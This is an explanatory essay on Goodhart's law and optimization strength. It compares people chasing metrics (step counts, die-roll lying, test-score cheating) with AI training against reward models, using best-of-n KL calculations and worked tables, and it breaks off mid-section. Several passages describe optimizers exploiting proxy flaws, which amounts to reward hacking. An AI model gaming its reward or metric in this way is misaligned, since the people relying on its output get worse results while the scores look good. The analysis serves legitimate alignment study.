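# Optimization strength and whether human metric-chasing understates how far AI systems diverge from a proxy

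## The claim, and what optimization strength means

Proxy optimization means pursuing a measurable stand-in for something that is hard to measure. People do it when they chase step counts, test scores or citation counts. AI developers do it when they train a model to raise a score that stands in for human approval. In both cases, the score can keep rising after what it stands for has stopped improving. The human cases are older and easier to picture, so people often use them to reason about AI. They may be a poor guide, because people rarely push a number as far as it will go, and a training process may push it much further.

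In *Value Capture*, the philosopher Nguyen (2024) describes a long European holiday that a relative took with two old friends, John and Shelley. Both friends wore Fitbits, which count steps. They would not go to the opera because it yielded too few steps, and they cancelled dinners when they had not reached their daily target. Nguyen doubts that the couple ever decided that steps mattered more than art or friendship. They followed the clear step count over vaguer considerations.

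The *goal* is what the person actually wants, such as health, and the *proxy* is the measurable stand-in, here the step count. Nguyen calls what happened to the couple *value capture*. In his definition, an agent has values that are rich, subtle or still unformed, and lives or works in a setting, often an institution, that offers an explicit version of some value, typically a simplified or quantified one. The agent adopts that version unchanged, and it comes to dominate their practical reasoning in the relevant domain.

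Nguyen counts a case as capture only if the metric dominates. Someone who wears a Fitbit for a few months and drops it if their body feels no better is not captured, because they have kept the proxy under control. A person can also be captured without professing the metric. An academic may still describe her aim as understanding while she judges every article by its citations. Groups can be captured too. Governments became heavily invested in their rank on the United Nations' Human Development Index, although no concrete reward depended on it and the committee behind the index had published long warnings about its crudeness.

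In the machine case, suppose developers want a language model to write good summaries. Developers often scored such models with ROUGE, an automatic comparison with summaries that people had written. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon et al., 2020) treats ROUGE as a rough proxy for quality and builds a different one. Stiennon and colleagues collected a large set of human judgements about which of two summaries was better, and trained a second model, a *reward model*, to predict those judgements. They then used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model by trial and error toward higher-scoring outputs, to raise the score the reward model gave to the summaries. The resulting summaries beat the human-written reference summaries, but the reward model's score, like the step count, is still only a proxy for what people wanted.

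Nguyen's definition fits the summarizer badly because it involves a metric displacing richer values. John and Shelley had other values that the step count could displace, but the reinforcement learning only optimized the summarizer for a score and included no richer notion of a good summary.

Both cases can be described with *Goodhart's law*, named after the economist Charles Goodhart. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) gives his original wording, which says that an observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for purposes of control. The popular version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," omits the word "pressure", but the dispute about human and machine cases is over how much pressure there is.

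### The argument

The case against relying on human examples has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People who come to care about a metric usually pursue it weakly, with limited effort and alongside other things they want.
2. AI training and search pursue a proxy strongly.
3. The stronger the pursuit, the further the proxy and the goal diverge.
4. So human cases understate how far AI systems will diverge from the goals behind their proxies.

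Manheim and Garrabrant come close to this claim in one sentence, where they write that the importance of Goodhart effects depends on how much power goes into optimizing the proxy, and that the effects are especially critical for AI because of its greater optimization power. Neth argues similarly in *Against Proxy Optimization*, forthcoming in *Philosophy and Phenomenological Research*. He writes that AI developers often train their systems with a lot of optimization pressure, and that this makes proxy failure likelier, by which he roughly means that pushing the proxy up eventually brings true value down. He expects the pressure will probably increase if developers keep adding computing power. He adds that a system used worldwide does more damage when its proxy fails than a single person does. That point is about the amount of harm, so it would hold even if people and machines optimized equally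 hard.

Neither work measures the difference in optimization pressure between people and machines. Neth proves results about proxy failure, but they describe where optimization ends up in the long run, and he says explicitly that they give no rate. They can't be used to determine whether a particular AI system has already passed the point where its proxy stops helping.

The conclusion also depends on the unstated assumption that the proxies are about equally good. A reward model fitted to a large set of human judgements may track its goal much more closely than a step count tracks health, and a closer proxy can withstand more optimization before it fails. In its 2022 post *Measuring Goodhart’s law*, OpenAI hoped to optimize much further once it had better reward models and training practices. If that happened, an AI system could optimize harder than a person and still diverge less.

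Critics also reply that institutions, unlike most individuals, can pursue a metric very hard, so human cases may include strong optimization. They add that developers restrain AI optimization, and that people who consider only raw optimization pressure overlook those restraints.

### Four ways for a proxy to fail

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four ways a proxy can diverge from its goal. In *regressional Goodhart*, selecting on an imperfect proxy also selects for its error. For example, the days with the highest step counts tend to be days when the wearer walked a lot and the device overcounted, so the true count is lower than the reading. In *extremal Goodhart*, selection reaches states where the usual relation between proxy and goal no longer holds. Their example is a wind gauge that works in ordinary weather but reads too low in winds beyond its design limits.

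*Causal Goodhart* occurs when someone intervenes on the proxy and breaks its causal link to the goal. For example, a teacher can raise students' grades by altering them, but the students learn nothing more. In *adversarial Goodhart*, an agent with different aims exploits the fact that somebody is using the proxy. In the stock example, which may be legend, the British authorities in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras, and some people bred cobras to collect it.

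The regressional type may not belong on this list. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, an online reply to an earlier version of the scheme, argues that it isn't Goodhart's law, because the proxy was imperfect before anyone aimed at it and doesn't necessarily become a worse measure at the top of its range.

That objection concerns the premise about strength. Suppose a score is the sum of the goal and an independent error, both normally distributed with mean zero and the same spread. On average, the goal is then half the score. When the score rises from 2 to 4, the average value of the goal doubles from 1 to 2, and so does the average gap between score and goal. Stronger selection therefore increases divergence even in this mild case, if "divergence" means that gap. If it means that the goal gets worse, errors of this sort never cause it, and the argument has to rest on some other kind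 of failure.

"Misleading" is also ambiguous, because human cases could be wrong about the size of the divergence or about its kind. If only the size is wrong, John and Shelley illustrate the right failure on too small a scale. They missed an opera and some dinners, and a stronger optimizer would lose more of the same. Anyone who knew how divergence grows with optimization strength could correct for that. But an optimizer that searched more thoroughly for steps might find that shaking the wrist raises the count with no walking at all. That failure is different in kind, and nobody could extrapolate to it from missed operas, because the weak cases include no smaller version of it.

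People alter grades, and they bred cobras if that story is true, so all four types have human examples. At most, then, the claim about kind is that one person's half-hearted pursuit of a number seldom goes far enough to produce the worse types.

### Strength as selection

*Optimization strength* is how far a process moves outcomes toward high proxy scores, compared with what would have happened without it. One way to measure it is by how unlikely a result at least as good would be by chance. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, proposed ranking all possible outcomes by preference, finding the share at least as good as the one achieved, and taking the base-2 logarithm of one over that share. For a proxy, the ranking is by proxy score instead of preference.

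Optimization strength is measured in *bits*. One bit means the outcome is in the top half of the possibilities, and each further bit halves that fraction. The second-best of eight outcomes is in the top quarter, which is 2 bits, and the best is 3 bits. Picking the best of n options gives log2(n) bits, so the best of 1,000 gives about 10.

AI developers use a procedure that matches this picture closely. In *best-of-n sampling*, a model produces n candidate answers and the developers keep the one with the highest proxy score. The usual measure of strength here is the *KL divergence* between the new distribution of answers and the original one. To compute it, take each answer that the optimized process gives, ask how many times likelier that answer has become, take the logarithm, and average. With natural logarithms the unit is the *nat*. One nat corresponds to a target smaller by a factor of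 about 2.72, and it equals about 1.44 bits. For best-of-n sampling the formula is

KL = ln(n) − (n − 1)/n.

*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives the integral for the KL divergence between the best of n answers and a single random answer. Each candidate has a percentile u under the proxy, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. A single random answer is equally likely to land at any percentile, so its density is 1. A candidate at u wins only if the other n − 1 all fall below it, so the winner's density is n·u^(n−1). The KL divergence is therefore the average of ln(n·u^(n−1)) over winners, which equals ln(n) plus (n − 1) times the average of ln(u). That average is −1/n, so the divergence is ln(n) − (n − 1)/n.

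For n = 8, ln(8) is 2.08, and subtracting 7/8 leaves about 1.20 nats. For n = 1,000, ln(1,000) is 6.91, and subtracting 0.999 leaves about 5.91 nats. These are roughly 1.7 and 8.5 bits, less than the 3 and 10 bits that log2(n) gives. They are lower because eight draws, for example, do not guarantee an answer from the top eighth of the model's range. All eight miss it about a third of the time. Drawing repeatedly until an answer fell inside the top eighth would give a KL divergence of exactly ln(8), or 3 bits.

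| Candidates (n) | Bits, log2(n) | KL divergence in nats | Chance that a 1-in-1,000 flaw wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3.0 | 1.20 | 0.8% |
| 64 | 6.0 | 3.17 | 6% |
| 1,000 | 10.0 | 5.91 | 63% |
| 60,000 | 15.9 | 10.00 | almost 100% |

The last column assumes, for illustration, that one answer in a thousand is bad but gets the highest score. Someone who samples single answers will rarely see one. Best-of-8 sampling returns one less than once in a hundred attempts, and best-of-1,000 sampling returns one most of the time. The model and the proxy are the same in every row. Garrabrant makes the general point in *Optimization Amplifies* that small errors stop being small under strong optimization pressure, so accuracy that was good enough under weaker pressure no longer is. The example also shows that weak optimization can mislead people about which kinds of flaw exist, since someone who only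 ever compared eight answers could reasonably conclude that this one did not.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) proved in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* that the formula, which earlier work had treated as an equality, gives an upper bound on the true KL divergence. It is exact when no two candidates ever tie. If a model always gave the same answer, picking the best of eight would change nothing, so the true divergence would be zero, but the formula would still give 1.20.

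Best-of-n also increases optimization strength slowly, because the KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of n. In settings such as summarization, OpenAI could typically reach about 10 nats with reinforcement learning before the true objective began to fall. Matching that by sampling would take around 60,000 candidates per question. OpenAI warns in the same post that "not all nats are equal", since different methods get different results from the same KL budget. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) still express optimization effort as a KL budget relative to a starting model in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, and note that performance can level off or decline beyond a certain budget.

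### What "strong" can mean

Bits and nats both need a baseline, which is what would have happened without the optimization. For best-of-n sampling, the baseline is the original model, and anyone with access can sample from it. A person's baseline is much harder to find. Demski (2019) explains why in *Selection vs Control*. A selection process tries out explicit options, gets feedback on each, and outputs one of them, so an observer can compare its choice with a random one. A control process, such as a heat-seeking missile, follows a single path on which every decision counts, so an observer has to imagine the paths it did not take. John and Shelley on holiday are controllers in this sense. Their baseline could be the number of steps they would have taken without the Fitbits, or with friends who hated opera, and each choice gives a different number of bits.

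"Strong" can refer to four properties of optimization that can vary independently. The best-of-n figures measure one of them, the number of options searched. A walker who compares eight routes home and takes the one with the most steps has applied 3 bits of optimization, and nobody compares 60,000 routes. The second is persistence, or how long the optimization continues. Best-of-n sampling makes one pass, while reinforcement learning continues over many rounds of adjustment. People can also persist for a long time. Nguyen has heard many say that, years after putting on a Fitbit, they found they had forgotten what it was for.

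Strength can also mean having fewer competing aims. John and Shelley optimize strongly in this sense, at least on holiday, because they put their step counts ahead of both dinner and the opera. Nguyen contrasts them with a would-be immigration activist who optimizes less strongly, consulting the law school rankings but then accepting a lower-ranked school that teaches activist work better. When an AI system is trained only against a reward model, there is nothing to trade off against the score unless the developers add something.

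The remaining sense is the ability to change the world. A government that wants to climb the Human Development Index can pass laws, while a summarizer produces text. This ability distorts attempts to measure the other three senses, as a reader's comment under *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) illustrates. Getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, so on Yudkowsky's measure the same person with the same wants can come out stronger or weaker depending on where they are. The same reader imagines two buttons, one that brings about the best possible world and one that delivers a taco. Pressing either takes the same effort, but the measured power differs enormously.

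Nobody has established a common scale for people and machines that covers all this. Yudkowsky conceded at the outset that exact values can't be calculated for the vast majority of real problems, and Manheim, in *What does Optimization Mean, Again?*, adds that even the space of possible states is a difficult concept. *Optimisation Measures* (2023) attempts a formal definition, with mostly negative results. It looks for a measure that changes smoothly, is unaffected by arbitrary shifts and rescalings of the utility function, is zero when expected utility has not changed, rises whenever expected utility rises, and works as an average over outcomes. It proves that any measure with all these properties is just expected utility with a different zero and unit, and so adds little to our understanding of optimization.

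Garrabrant's proposal, which the same post describes, drops the averaging requirement. It measures optimization as the smallest change from the default distribution, in KL divergence, that would have produced a result at least as good. In principle, this would put a summarizer and a holidaymaker on the same scale, though somebody would still have to supply the holidaymaker's default distribution.

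So anyone who claims that AI systems optimize harder than people has to check the claim in each of the four senses. A summarizer that keeps the best of 1,000 candidates searches far more options than John and Shelley did, with no competing aim affecting the choice, but it runs once and produces only a summary. The couple searched very little, but they pursued their count for an entire holiday, gave up a good deal for it, and could rearrange a friend's evenings to suit it.

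## Why people usually pursue a metric only part of the way

The argument's first premise is that people who come to care about a metric usually pursue it weakly. Even John and Shelley, who gave up an opera for their step counts, pursued steps only part of the way. They went on a long holiday with a friend, though two people who wanted nothing except steps could have stayed at home and walked all day. Whether the premise is true in general depends on what held them back and how reliably it works.

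John, Caldwell and colleagues (2024), in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, offer a general account of such restraints. They argue that pressure pushing a proxy away from its goal arises whenever feedback rewards or selects agents by their proxy scores and there are ways of raising those scores that are partly independent of the goal. The pressure doesn't guarantee failure, because constraints may work against it, and John and colleagues count an agent's other objectives among those constraints. In their scheme, a teacher's wish to see her pupils learn is a constraint just as a locked cupboard for the exam papers is, since both limit how far she pushes the test scores. They also report that many commentators expect the pressure to rise with the stakes.

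### Competing motives

A small example shows how much a competing motive can limit the pursuit of a metric. Suppose a person has 10 hours to divide between a measured good, such as walking, and an unmeasured one, such as time with friends. If she spends x hours on the first and y hours on the second, the true value of her time is ln(x) + ln(y), so the two goods matter equally and each has diminishing returns.

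Now suppose the metric has led her to overvalue the measured good. She acts as if she were maximizing w·ln(x) + (1 − w)·ln(y), where w is the weight she puts on that good. She reaches the maximum when an extra minute is worth the same to her spent on either good, which means w/x = (1 − w)/y. Since x and y add up to 10, this gives x = 10w. The weight w ranges from 0.5, where she doesn't overvalue the measured good at all, to 1, where she cares about nothing else.

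| Weight on x (w) | Hours on x | Hours on y | True value | Equivalent hours, split evenly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 5 | 3.22 | 10.0 |
| 0.7 | 7 | 3 | 3.04 | 9.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 1 | 2.20 | 6.0 |
| 0.99 | 9.9 | 0.1 | −0.01 | 2.0 |

The last column expresses the true value as the number of hours that would have been just as good if she had divided them evenly. At w = 0.7 she cares more than twice as much about the metric as about her friends, and she loses the equivalent of 50 minutes. At w = 0.9 she loses four hours, and at 0.99, when her friends get six minutes, she loses eight. So a small remaining motive prevents most of the loss, and someone who studied only mildly captured people would find very little wrong with them.

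As w approaches 1, the loss in true value grows without limit because the logarithm falls without bound as y approaches zero. The logarithm is the right choice if y is something like sleep, which nobody can do without. If the true value were √x + √y instead, an even split would give 4.47 and spending all 10 hours on x would give 3.16, about 71 percent as much. The harm from total capture therefore depends on whether a person can live without what she neglects.

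The example also leaves out cases where someone raises the metric without gaining what it is meant to measure. In the example, the measured good is worth having, and the only harm comes from neglecting the other good. But a walker who raises her step count by shaking her wrist gets neither exercise nor friends.

Nguyen suspects that step counts took priority for the couple partly because there was no "Artbit or Friendbit" to compete with them. Accounting researchers have tested a related idea in their work on *surrogation*, in which managers treat a performance measure as if it were the strategy it stands for. For example, a firm whose strategy is to please its customers may run a satisfaction survey, and its managers may start working to raise the score. In *Lost in Translation*, Choi, Hecht and Tayler (2012) predicted that managers would be more prone to this when their pay depended on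 one measure of the strategy than when it depended on several, and their two experiments supported the prediction. Those measures all stood for the same strategy, whereas a Friendbit and a Fitbit would measure different goals. Still, the results suggest that a number influences people more when it is the only one in view.

### Satiation, fatigue and narrow search

The logarithm in the example already includes some satiation. Going from one hour of walking to two adds 0.69 to its value, while going from eight to nine adds only 0.12. Fatigue would make the later hours worth even less.

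A target gives people a point at which to stop. Someone who walks at 100 steps a minute would reach a daily target of 10,000 in an hour and forty minutes. If she walked through all sixteen of her waking hours, she would take 96,000 steps, so by stopping at the target she takes about a tenth of the steps she could. John and Shelley cancelled dinner on days when they had missed their target, which suggests that they went ahead with dinner on other days.

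Satiation restrains people who have a fixed target much more than people who compete for a rank. An academic who wants more citations than her rivals can't stop at any particular number, because her rivals are also collecting them. John and colleagues observe that when performance is judged relative to other people's, the proxy often inflates, because agents find a way to produce more of it and the level they need rises to match. They think this has happened with school grades.

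Inattention also holds people back, since somebody who forgets about her step count for an afternoon takes fewer steps. But it can also help a metric replace the goal it stands for. *Surrogation: The Roles of Measurement and Cognitive Effort* supports the theory that managers confuse the measure with the strategy because this takes less mental effort than keeping the two apart. Nguyen makes a similar point about daily life, where people in a rush need simple rules and a vague idea of health is hard to use. A tired or distracted person may pursue the number less energetically and also forget more completely what it was for, but only the weaker pursuit supports the premise that people usually pursue a metric only part of the way.

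The remaining limit is that people consider few options. Someone trying to raise her step count might compare eight routes home, but she is unlikely to list every way to raise the count. If one idea in a thousand would raise it without walking, trying one idea at random gives her a 0.1 percent chance of finding it.

Narrow search protects a person working alone for much longer than it protects a large group of people who talk to each other. If 1,000 people each try one idea, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding the trick, the chance that at least one of them finds it is 63 percent, the same as the chance that best-of-1,000 sampling returns a one-in-a-thousand flaw. The others can then copy it. John and colleagues argue that even where agents are passive and explore only by random variation, the system will sooner or later find whatever raises the proxy most efficiently, regardless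 of what that does to the goal. They add that actions that serve only the proxy often seem to take less effort than actions that serve both the proxy and the goal.

### Reluctance to cheat

Lying is often the quickest way to raise a number, and economists have a simple experiment for measuring how many people will do it. Fischbacher and Heusi (2008) told participants that their roll of a die would determine their pay. In the standard form of this experiment, participants roll in private, and researchers pay them in proportion to the number they report. The researchers can't tell whether any one person lied, but they can tell whether a group did, because an honest group reports each number about equally often.

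The design removes almost every other restraint. There are only six options, so anyone can find the best one. Saying "six" takes no more effort than saying "two", and nobody can be caught. Fischbacher and Heusi therefore reason that when people refrain from lying, they must be responding to social rules, which they may have internalized, or to their own preferences.

*Preferences for Truth-telling* (Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond, 2016) combined 90 studies that used this task or a close variant, such as reporting a private coin flip, with more than 44,000 people in 47 countries. It put every report on a common scale, where −1 is the lowest-paying report, 0 is the average pay from honest reporting, and 1 is the highest-paying report. If people had no objection to lying, everyone would score 1.

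The average was 0.234, so people gave up about three-quarters of what they could have gained by lying. If the die paid one dollar per spot, honest people would earn $3.50 on average, people who always claimed a six would earn $6, and a score of 0.234 would correspond to about $4.09. Abeler and colleagues report that even in the countries with the most lying, the average score was only around 0.5.

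In almost all of the experiments with a six-sided die, participants reported a five more often than one time in six, so an average like this doesn't come entirely from a quarter of people lying as much as possible while the rest tell the truth. Some people evidently lied but stopped short of the highest number, even though reporting a six would have been no harder. They may have thought that a six would look suspicious, or they may not have wanted to stray too far from what they had rolled.

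These results don't fit well with the idea that pressure rises with the stakes. The most a participant could gain by lying ranged from a few cents to $50, a 500-fold difference, but the amount barely affected behaviour. Abeler and colleagues found that an extra dollar of incentive changed the average score by −0.005 across studies and by 0.003 across treatments within a study. Some experiments asked each person for dozens of reports, and repetition was associated with slightly more honest reporting.

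Reluctance to lie evidently doesn't work like the competing good in the 10-hour example. If a person started with equal weights and came to care 500 times as much about x, her w would rise from 0.5 to 0.998 and she would spend about one minute on y. Die-rollers don't behave like that. Many seem to treat honesty as a limit on what they will do for money, and they don't give up a little more of it each time the payment for lying rises.

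But how far people go depends on the circumstances. Abeler and colleagues ran experiments with more than 1,600 people to find out why people tell the truth. Participants exaggerated significantly less when a computer made the random draw, which let the researchers look up the true result. In another comparison, participants drew from an urn, and raising the chance of the high-paying result from 10 to 60 percent increased the share of people who lied to earn more by almost 30 percentage points. Only two of the explanations the researchers considered passed all their tests, and both combined a wish to be honest with a wish to be seen as honest. On that account, part of people's restraint comes from having an audience, and it weakens when high reports are common because a false one then looks less suspicious.

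It would be rash to conclude from die-roll experiments that stakes never matter. Fifty dollars is small compared with a salary, and Abeler and colleagues have no data on larger payments, though they think these are unlikely to make everyone report the maximum. *The Truth About Lies*, a review by Gerlach, Teodorescu and Hertwig of 565 experiments on four kinds of dishonesty task, describes the existing findings on when people cheat as partly unclear and even contradictory.

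### When jobs depend on the number

In *Rotten Apples*, Jacob and Levitt (2003) studied Chicago's public schools, where pupils took a yearly multiple-choice test of reading and mathematics. Before 1996, parents and teachers mainly used the scores to see how a child was getting on. That year, a new chief executive began to hold schools and pupils accountable for them. The district put a school on probation if fewer than 15 percent of its pupils reached national norms in reading. If a school on probation failed to improve, the district could close it and dismiss or reassign the staff. In some grades, the district also stopped promoting pupils who scored below a minimum.

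Jacob and Levitt estimated how many teachers or administrators changed pupils' answers or gave pupils the correct ones. They had every pupil's answer to every question from 1993 to 2000, and looked for two signs of cheating. The first was a classroom whose scores jumped one year and then fell or barely grew the next, since pupils who were given answers hadn't learned the material. The second was a suspicious pattern of answers, such as a long run of identical answers from many pupils, or pupils who missed easy questions but got hard ones right. These two signs are only weakly related in honest classrooms. Jacob and Levitt found far more classrooms with both than that weak relationship would produce, and used the excess as their estimate of cheating.

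They estimated that serious cheating occurred in about 4 to 5 percent of classrooms each year. The figure ranged from 3.4 to 5.6 percent depending on how strictly they defined the two signs. A retest in 2002 supported the method. The classrooms they most suspected had gained 28.8 points in reading since the previous year, about twice the city average. A few weeks later, their pupils took another version of the test under conditions that ruled out teacher cheating, and lost 16.2 of those points. Classrooms with large gains and no suspicious answers scored slightly higher on the reading retest than on the first test.

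The apparent share of classrooms whose teachers would not cheat, around 95 percent, is too high, because Jacob and Levitt's method missed a good deal of cheating. When they tested it by altering real answer sheets, it detected the changes less than 60 percent of the time if they corrected six answers for half a class, and only 4 percent of the time if they corrected three answers for a quarter of a class. They also left out a milder practice that appeared to be quite common, in which teachers filled in questions that pupils had left blank at the end of the test. This could only help, since there was no penalty for guessing. Jacob and Levitt considered it a different kind of act from changing wrong answers to right ones, and perhaps many teachers did too.

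A teacher who refuses to cheat may still work hard to raise scores. Jacob and Levitt cite research on schools that moved teaching time away from untested subjects or placed more pupils in special education. Other schools served pupils more calories on test days, or were especially likely to suspend disruptive pupils during the testing period. Schools can do all of this without altering answer sheets. The 4 to 5 percent is the share of classrooms where someone cheated, so we can infer little from it about how hard everyone else tried to raise scores in other ways.

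Stakes did affect cheating in Chicago. In classrooms whose pupils' earlier scores were one standard deviation below the average, each of the two new policies raised the chance of cheating on a given test by roughly half a percentage point, so together they about doubled the baseline of 1.1 percent. Classrooms one standard deviation above the average showed no significant change. Their pupils were in little danger of missing the minimum, and their schools were very unlikely to face probation. This pattern fits satiation at a target, since teachers who were already safe had no reason to push harder.

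Practical obstacles also limited cheating in Chicago. Cheating was 65 percent less likely in mixed-grade classrooms, where pupils took two different versions of the test at once, which made changing answers more trouble. It was about 50 percent more likely where teachers gave the test to their own pupils. Teachers were presumably just as conscientious in one kind of classroom as in another, so some of their restraint was due to inconvenience.

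The Chicago findings can be consistent with the die-roll findings. In both settings, most people did not cheat, or at least not detectably. Probation threatened people's jobs, which no die-roll experiment did, yet it raised the cheating rate by only about one classroom test in a hundred. The commentators are right that the stakes matter, but the effect was concentrated among people who were close to losing something.

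### Captured people and paid people

Nearly all of these participants gamed a number to get some other reward. The die-rollers wanted money, and a teacher who changed answers wanted to keep her job or her school. The people Nguyen describes as captured by a metric are different because they sincerely value the number.

Nguyen illustrates this distinction with the *US News and World Report* rankings of American law schools, which the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder studied. Administrators had to chase the rankings because donations and applications fell when a school dropped a few places, but their own values could stay the same. Some prospective students were also responding to incentives, since employers look at rankings, but Espeland and Sauder found that most students seemed to care about the ranking directly and treated "best school" and "highest-ranked school" as the same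 thing. Nguyen considers the students captured and the administrators merely badly incentivized.

The main finding of the die-roll experiments is that people are reluctant to falsify a number. Many people who, like the students, have been captured by a metric are probably reluctant too, though for a slightly different reason: they still care about what it measures. A man who wants to walk more will not strap his Fitbit to the dog, because he could no longer tell from the count how much he had walked. An academic who judges her articles by their citations still believes she is pursuing understanding, and buying citations would make that hard to believe. Someone who had come to want the number for its own sake would have less reason not to falsify it, but it isn't clear how many people ever get that far.

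The other restraints carry over less well. A person who pursues a number for pay stops when the pay stops, or when more points would bring no further reward, as the safer classrooms in Chicago did. The governments that chased their rank on the Human Development Index were not working for a reward that could run out. A paid person also keeps her original values, so she can see what she gives up for the metric. An administrator who cuts a programme for poor students to protect the school's ranking may hate doing it and may cut no more than she must. A student who has never worked out what she wants from law school has nothing to compare the ranking with. In the 10-hour example, a bonus may lead someone to act as if w were 0.9 while she still believes it should be 0.5. She will go back to 0.5 when the bonus ends, whereas a captured person believes that w should be 0.9.

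Under Nguyen's definition, the metric has to dominate only in the relevant domain, so captured people still have some protection from it elsewhere. A student can choose her law school by its ranking and still choose her friends, her city and her bedtime for other reasons. John and Shelley's case is striking because their metric spread from exercise to evenings out.

The surrogation experiments come closest to testing people captured by a metric. *Surrogation* found that managers confuse a measure with the strategy behind it even when their pay doesn't depend on it, so a number alone is enough to cause the confusion. This supports Nguyen's view that clear numbers attract people with or without a reward. A later paper, *Strategy Selection, Surrogation, and Strategic Performance Measurement Systems* (Choi, Hecht and Tayler, 2013), found that managers who had helped select the strategy were less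 prone to the confusion, perhaps because they had a better idea of what the measure was for. Their use of the measure resembles the controlled use of a proxy that Nguyen contrasts with capture.

But these experiments test whether managers mistake the measure for the goal, not how far they then pursue it. A manager who makes that mistake may still pursue the measure lazily. The premise is therefore best supported where people would have to lie for a reward, and less well supported where they sincerely value a number and can raise it honestly for years.

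### The few who go all the way

A minority of people do pursue a metric as far as they can. The die-roll and coin-flip studies can identify them only when the same person reports many times, since anyone can roll one six. In repeated coin-flip experiments, Abeler and colleagues found that fewer than 1 in 20 participants always reported the winning side. In some of these experiments, an honest person had less than a one-in-a-trillion chance of doing so. Most participants reported no extra wins or only a few more than expected by chance.

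Addiction may be a more serious case, because it weakens the competing motives that restrain most people. John and colleagues describe dopamine as one of the brain's proxies for value, and addictive drugs as a way of raising that proxy directly. The brain then overvalues the drug and undervalues everything else, sometimes so much that a person neglects basic bodily and social needs. John and colleagues add that most people consciously restrain their impulses toward drugs and other harmful habits day to day, with help from laws and social pressure.

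A small minority can matter a great deal if somebody rewards the highest scores. Suppose 1,000 employees each flip a coin ten times in private and report the number of heads. Forty of them always claim ten, and the other 960 are honest. The chance of getting ten heads is 1 in 1,024, so roughly one honest employee will report ten. An employer who promotes everyone who reports ten heads will promote about 41 people, 40 of them liars, even though 96 percent of the staff told the truth. An organization that hires and promotes by a metric can therefore pursue it much harder than its typical member would.

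## How a proxy that works under weak pressure fails at the extremes

In the coin-flip example, most employees reported accurately, but nearly all of the highest reports were false. Whether stronger selection does harm depends largely on where a proxy's worst errors fall. With some kinds of error, selecting harder brings diminishing gains but never a loss, while with others the proxy works well up to some level of pressure and then results get worse.

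### When pushing harder only brings smaller gains

Regressional Goodhart is the mild case. As in the earlier example, when true quality and error are independent and normally distributed with the same spread, the expected quality is half the score. The table shows the effect of picking the top-scoring option when quality and error both have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one.

| Options compared | Average top score | Average true quality of the winner |
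|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 |

The gap between score and quality widens from 1.1 to 2.7, but quality still rises in every row. The gains shrink as the number of options grows. Going from 10 options to 100 adds about 0.7 to the winner's quality, while going from 1,000 to 10,000 adds about 0.4 and takes a hundred times as many extra options. According to *Photons = Tokens* (2026), the proxy gain from choosing the best of n options generally grows roughly with √(2 ln n), and the real gain and the waste are fixed shares of it that depend on the quality of the proxy. If the error had a third of the variance of the goal, three-quarters of the proxy gain would be real.

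Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, extend this to cases where goal and error are correlated. Let the goal have variance a, the error variance b, and the two together covariance c. Among options that score above a high threshold m, the expected goal is then approximately

(a + c) / (a + b + 2c) × m.

Setting a = b = 1 and c = 0 gives the one half above. The fraction doesn't depend on m, so when goal and error are jointly normal, a proxy that helps under weak selection keeps helping in the same proportion under strong selection. If all proxies were like this, human cases would be an excellent guide to AI systems, because anyone could measure the fraction in a weak case and apply it to a strong one.

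Majka and El-Mhamdi prove that, for such a proxy, the correlation between score and goal *among the selected options* falls toward zero as the threshold rises. The selected options all have similar scores, so the remaining differences in score are a poor guide to which is best. Someone who checked only whether the score ranked these options correctly might conclude that the proxy had stopped working, although raising the threshold would still improve the average selected option. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this *benign* Goodhart.

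### One bad option in a thousand

Now suppose the proxy is perfectly accurate for 999 options in every 1,000, and the quality of those options follows the standard normal distribution. The remaining option has a true quality of −5 but a proxy score of +10. Four people each choose the highest-scoring option and differ only in how many they compare.

| Options compared | Chance that a bad option wins | Average score of the winner | Average true quality of the winner |
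|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 10% | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 7.5 | −2.0 |
| 10,000 | almost 100% | 10.0 | −5.0 |

With 1,000 options, the chance that none is bad is 0.999 to the power 1,000, or 0.368. In that case the winner's quality averages 3.24. Otherwise the winner is a bad option, with a quality of −5. The winner's average quality is therefore 0.368 × 3.24 − 0.632 × 5, or about −2.0.

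Average quality peaks at about 1.9 when the search covers around 50 options, and it falls below the average for a random pick a little before 500 options. The person who compared 100 options is past the peak but still does better than the person who compared 10. Anyone who knew only those two results would expect further searching to help, and would be badly wrong about the third and fourth results.

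Ordinary checks on the proxy would not have given much cause for concern either. Across all the options, the correlation between score and quality is about 0.89, which would be impressive for most measures people use.

Some weak searchers can still pick the bad option if there are enough of them. If they noticed that it had scored far above anything else they had seen, they could work out that a wider search would nearly always pick it. They might instead put it down to bad luck and expect the risk to stay at about 1 percent in a wider search.

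More selection pressure does more harm only when the proxy's worst errors are near the top of its range. Suppose the proxy had rated the bad option +2 instead of +10. Someone comparing 10 options would still choose it nearly 1 percent of the time, but someone comparing 1,000 would almost certainly find a sound option that scored above 2, so stronger selection would protect people from the flaw.

### Two ways to leave the familiar range

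Manheim and Garrabrant divide extremal Goodhart into two forms, and weak optimization gives much better warning of one than of the other.

One form of this failure is called *model insufficiency*. Someone learns a simplified relation between proxy and goal that fits ordinary cases well but fails outside them. For example, suppose the true benefit of x units of some activity is x − x²/20, and everyone observed so far has done between 0 and 1 unit. In that range, the straight line benefit = x is off by at most 5 percent of x. An optimizer that uses the line will keep raising x, but the true benefit peaks at 5 when x is 10, returns to zero when x is 20, and is −15 when x is 30.

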